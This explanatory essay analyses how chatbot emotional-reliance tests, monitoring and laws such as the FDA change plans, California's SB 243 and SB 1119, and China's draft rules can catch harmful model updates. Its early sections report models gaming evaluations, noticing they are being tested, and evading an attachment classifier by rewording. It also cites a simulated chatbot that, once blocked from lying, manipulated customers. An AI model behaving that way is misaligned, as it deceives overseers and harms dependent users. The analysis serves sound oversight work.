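OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models how to handle emotional reliance and to track how well they do. A company should train for the behavior it wants, but the more closely the training follows the test, the less a high score indicates about how the models handle conversations the test leaves out.

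A model could learn to recognize the test's typical lonely user, who says outright that they prefer ChatGPT to people, and respond with a paragraph about the value of friendship. Its score on the reliance test would improve, but it might still encourage attachment in a user who shows it less directly, such as by saying good night to the model every evening.

Models can also treat a session as a possible test. When OpenAI simulated coding work with GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original work sessions, which came from several models. Nobody has reported the equivalent figure for conversations about loneliness, but a scripted user who pleads with a chatbot for 20 messages may be easier to recognize as a test than simulated coding work.

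OpenAI already keeps some tests for other risks separate from training. Astra's fixed jailbreak tests try to trick the model into giving forbidden help, and half the prompts in each test came from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. OpenAI also built several alignment tests after it finished training Astra. It does not mention any such separation in its description of the reliance test.

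The same argument applies to the data a company collects after release. Suppose OpenAI rewarded its models for not triggering the classifier that flags emotional attachment. The flags would become rarer, but partly because the model had learned to encourage attachment in words the classifier doesn't recognize. This would look like an improvement, but the company could no longer rely on the classifier to warn it of the problem. Something similar happened in the simulated booking experiment, where a chatbot stopped lying once a filter caught its lies, then learned to talk customers out of their trips.

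A company can avoid this by reserving some monitoring data that it never uses as a reward or a training example. It could set aside a random sample of users, survey them about how easily they could cut down their use, and have a separate group of clinicians review their conversations. If the ordinary reliance score improves but the reserved measures don't, the company has probably trained its model to pass the test.

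The main objection is that harmful conversations are rare and useful for training, so setting them aside for tests could leave faults unrepaired. ChatGPT has enough of these conversations for both uses. In a billion messages, about 300,000 would show heightened attachment at OpenAI's estimated rate, and reserving a tenth of them would leave 270,000 for training. A small companion app might have only a few hundred examples. It could reserve them for three months, then release them for training and start collecting a new set. If reviewers find someone in immediate danger, the company should help that person whether the conversation is reserved for tests or used for training.

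Reserved data can also lose its independence without anyone training on it. Suppose a candidate that should fail has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the company makes a small change after each failure and tests again, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whoever holds the reserved data should limit how often the training team can use it, and record the failures as well as the pass.

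## Legal checks on products that change after release

OpenAI writes its own tests for emotional reliance and decides what to do when a model scores badly. A law could limit that discretion. US regulators already approve certain changes to medical software before the manufacturer makes them. California and New York have passed rules for companion chatbots, but these rules mostly cover warnings and the treatment of suicidal users. Carmakers recall faulty software in cars that are already on the road. Of these three approaches, advance approval is best suited to catching a harm that develops slowly, such as dependence, but regulators designed it for products with a much narrower purpose than a chatbot.

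### How the FDA approves changes in advance

A manufacturer generally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A company that often retrains its AI software could therefore have to apply repeatedly. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan instead, which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

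The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain a description of the changes, a protocol for testing them and an assessment of their impact. Manufacturers should describe a limited number of specific changes and state how often they expect updates, whether every device will get the same update, and whether software will make the changes without human review. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests limiting their range. Medical software retrained every few hours, as Cursor's coding agent was, could therefore in principle fit within a plan.

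The test protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and tell users what has changed. It sets pass marks in advance and requires separate data for training and testing. If a new version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version. The manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This makes it harder to retest a bad version until it passes by luck.

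Each new version should meet the plan's performance requirements when compared with both the original device and the version it replaces. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. Three updates that each lose one point would all pass if the manufacturer compared each only with the version before it, but the third would fail against the original because it would detect only 92%.

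In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes interact and what they do together. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows why the combination matters, since each of its main changes had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies. In one scenario, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need new permission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.

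Other changes fall outside a plan because they bring in new technology or new users. Under its plan, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could run on additional smartphones, but it couldn't use a heat-sensing camera or be released in a version for patients. A planned change can also fall outside if the manufacturer doesn't follow the protocol. In an example about ventilator settings, a company must apply again because it has to evaluate its model against a different reference standard from the one it promised to use.

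The FDA's guidance on writing a plan isn't binding, but manufacturers have to follow a plan once the agency has authorized it. If they make significant changes outside the plan, the FDA can seize products or seek a court order.

### What a plan for a chatbot could contain

The FDA's plans are for medical devices, so an ordinary companion app doesn't need one. The example plan below is for a chatbot trained on user signals, and all its limits are invented.

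| Part of the plan | What the company would commit to |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the model every month, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings making up at most 10% of the reward. Never reward session length or return visits. Release the same model to all adults. |
| Test protocol | Before each release, break policy in no more than 2% of replies on a reserved test of emotional reliance. Every three months, run a 42-day test and show that dependence has risen by less than 0.1 standard deviations since the approved version. |
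| Impact assessment | Explain how training on ratings could increase flattery, which users are most at risk, and how the new training could interact with memory and voice features. |

A longer memory or a more expressive voice would need separate approval, since either could change how people relate to the chatbot. Adding return visits to the training reward or marketing a homework helper as a friend would also need separate approval.

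The 42-day test requires the company to show that any increase in dependence is small, which is harder than finding no significant increase. Suppose a company tests 100 people in each group and measures no difference. The margin of error is about 0.28 standard deviations, so the true increase could be well above 0.1, and the candidate would fail under the illustrative plan. It would pass if the rule blocked only statistically significant increases, which would give companies a reason to run small tests. With 1,600 people per group, the margin of error would shrink to about 0.07, and the same result would pass under the plan. The FDA's patient-monitor example uses this kind of rule, called a non-inferiority margin.

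A plan like this would have required OpenAI to disclose the new reward signal based on users' ratings before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, and to assess that signal together with the changes to memory and training data. But OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test at the time. If its plan had also lacked one, the update could have passed unless a reviewer noticed the omission.

A pass mark is also much easier to set for most medical software than for a chatbot. A radiologist can check an X-ray to see whether a feeding tube is in the wrong place, but the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed about which were desirable. A regulator of chatbots would have to choose whose judgment counts, and would probably find it easier to set limits for emotional reliance than for the gradual loss of a skill.

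### What the companion chatbot laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the law.

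Operators must tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year on their protocols and how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

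New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The state's notices reach more people than California's break reminders do. Operators must tell every user that they aren't communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction (required no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues (Counsel Stack, *Notifications*, 2026).

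These rules could save lives in a crisis, but they seem unlikely to do much about dependence. A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never reach California's three-hour reminder. Research cited by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also suggests that many users know, when they reflect on it, that a companion isn't a real person but still find the contact meaningful, so reminding them wouldn't correct a false belief.

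China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed broader rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them addicted. Providers would have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over when a user threatened suicide. They would also have to let users leave emotional companionship services freely, which would rule out many of the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Providers would need separate consent to train on users' conversations.

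The draft also required a safety assessment when a provider launched a human-like service or when new technology significantly changed an existing one. These terms could change before a final version, as California's did.

| Rule | Disclosures | Crisis response | Design goals | Assessment before a major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| New York's law | Yes | Yes | No | No |
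| China's 2025 draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The assessment is probably more useful for addressing the selection loop than the ban on certain design goals. A company that keeps whichever candidate version has the best retention can truthfully say that it never aimed to make anyone dependent. An assessment could still reveal the dependence if the company were required to measure it.

### The engagement limit that California dropped

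An earlier version of California's SB 243, from March 2025, went further. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. It would also have required regular third-party audits.

The final law contains neither the engagement limit nor the audits. Trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had opposed a version that contained both, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting and narrowed the bill in other ways, and some supporters withdrew their support.

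The engagement limit would have been difficult to enforce, partly because a chatbot that explains tax forms well also encourages people to use it more. The clause also covered the chatbot's behavior, not its training, so an operator might have kept rewarding return visits in training as long as no single reply looked like pressure. A narrower rule could ban particular training rewards, such as the one Chai used in 2023 to make sessions less likely to end. An inspector could check the company's training code for such rewards without judging whether each reply was manipulative.

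Rules about outputs are also hard to comply with when a system's replies vary unpredictably. SB 300 would require operators to prevent their chatbots from producing or facilitating the exchange of sexually explicit material with minors, rather than only take reasonable measures to do so. TechNet and other industry groups objected that one failure could then make even a careful company liable. A limit on the rate of harmful replies would avoid this problem, but many people would accept nothing short of prevention for sexual content involving children.

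### Risk assessments for children

In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, a second companion chatbot law, named after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

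The new legislation requires operators to assess risks before they release a chatbot, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). GovBuddy's summary, *SB 1119* (2026), describes a yearly assessment of risks to children and an independent audit whose reports stay confidential. An earlier version of the bill required operators to consider how likely harm was, how risks differed by age and what made children vulnerable, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*. Assessing vulnerable groups separately could reveal harm that an average across all users would hide.

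This comes much closer to a review gate than SB 243, but it is meant to protect children, and many of the people attached to GPT-4o were adults. A yearly assessment can also miss a harmful update. If OpenAI had assessed GPT-4o only once in its first year, at least four of its five major updates could have reached users without a new assessment. To catch harmful updates, a company would need to repeat the assessment before each major update and treat any change to the training reward as a major update.

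California also passed a law that day requiring social media companies to either stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto because it thought the definition of an addictive feature was so broad that the law would amount to a ban on social media for under-16s. Chatbots would be even harder to regulate this way, because flattery can appear anywhere in what a model writes, whereas autoplay is a single feature that a company can switch off.

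### What outside auditors could check

Keeping audits confidential makes it easier to give auditors access to private conversations and unreleased test results. But it also prevents parents from using the reports to compare chatbots. California could publish basic results for each product, such as whether it passed and which risks the auditor examined, without revealing anyone's conversations.

The auditor also needs to be free to reach conclusions the company dislikes. The Associated Press reports that other California laws signed that week require the state to set rules for independent organizations that evaluate AI models and to create a registry of auditors. The auditors must be financially independent of the companies they audit. Anthropic supported these laws.

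An audit that only checks whether a company follows its own procedures could easily miss the problem. Such an auditor might have found little wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI had run its usual tests. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask what those tests left out.

### Tesla's recall of the rolling stop

Tesla's recall in February 2022 shows how quickly a company can withdraw a behavior once it decides to. A function in Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when the system detected no other traffic or pedestrians nearby. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was concerned that this could increase the risk of a crash. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with an over-the-air software update, so owners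 didn't have to take their cars in for repair.

Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the function. But it had introduced the function in October 2020, so some cars had been able to roll through stop signs for more than a year. Tesla could correct the whole fleet at once because the cars shared software, which is also how the behavior had spread to thousands of them. A recall can begin only after a company or regulator recognizes a defect, and by then people have usually been exposed to it.

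Tesla's engineers had built the rolling stop deliberately, which made it easier to remove than a trait a chatbot has picked up from user ratings. It also broke a clear traffic rule, and anyone at the intersection could see the violation. No comparable rule prohibits excessive warmth in a chatbot, and a regulator might need months of data to establish that it was harming people.

Turning off the rolling stop also ended the danger, but dependence on a chatbot may continue after the company withdraws the model that caused it. Some GPT-4o users tried to rebuild the model when OpenAI retired it. A chatbot recall order might therefore have to include help for affected users, such as advance notice and support in cutting down their use, as well as a new version.

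Lawsuits are slower than recalls. In 2023, California and 28 other states sued Meta, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children. Meta agreed in 2026 to settle the case by paying up to $18 billion and strengthening its child safety measures, the Associated Press reports. The prospect of such a payment may deter other companies, but the settlement came too late for teenagers who had grown up using those features.

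### Safety fixes that can't wait

The main objection to advance review is that it could delay the repair of a dangerous fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and began withdrawing it within days. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's permission first, people would have kept using the flattering version during the review.

This is a good argument for reviewing urgent fixes separately, but a weaker one against reviewing ordinary updates, because delaying a change such as a warmer voice by six weeks would harm no one. US medical device rules already make a similar distinction. The maker of a high-risk device can make certain safety changes, such as strengthening a warning, before the FDA approves them.

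A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference a fast route could make. Suppose a fault produces 10,000 harmful replies a day, and an ordinary review takes 30 days. Waiting for approval would allow 300,000 harmful replies. Now suppose the company can release its fix at once, with a review after 14 days. Nine times out of ten the fix works completely, and one time in ten it backfires and doubles the harm until the review reverses it. The expected number of harmful replies over the 30 days is

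0.1 × (14 × 20,000 + 16 × 10,000) = 44,000

The fast route would do less harm on average unless more than about two-thirds of fixes backfired.

However, companies would have a reason to call ordinary updates safety fixes. An update might improve the response to suicidal users and also make the chatbot more affectionate, and the regulator could let the second change through because of the first. The fast route should therefore cover only changes that a company can separate from the rest of an update, such as adding a crisis referral, turning off a feature or restoring an approved version. It should exclude new training on user ratings, because nobody can be sure in advance what else such training will change.

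Even a narrow fix needs a later review. In the simulated booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering out lies about failed bookings led the chatbot to talk customers out of their trips instead. A fast approval could expire after two weeks unless the company showed that the fix had worked and hadn't caused a new problem. If the fault involved dependence, two weeks would be too short to see the full effect, so the company would also have to follow some users for longer.
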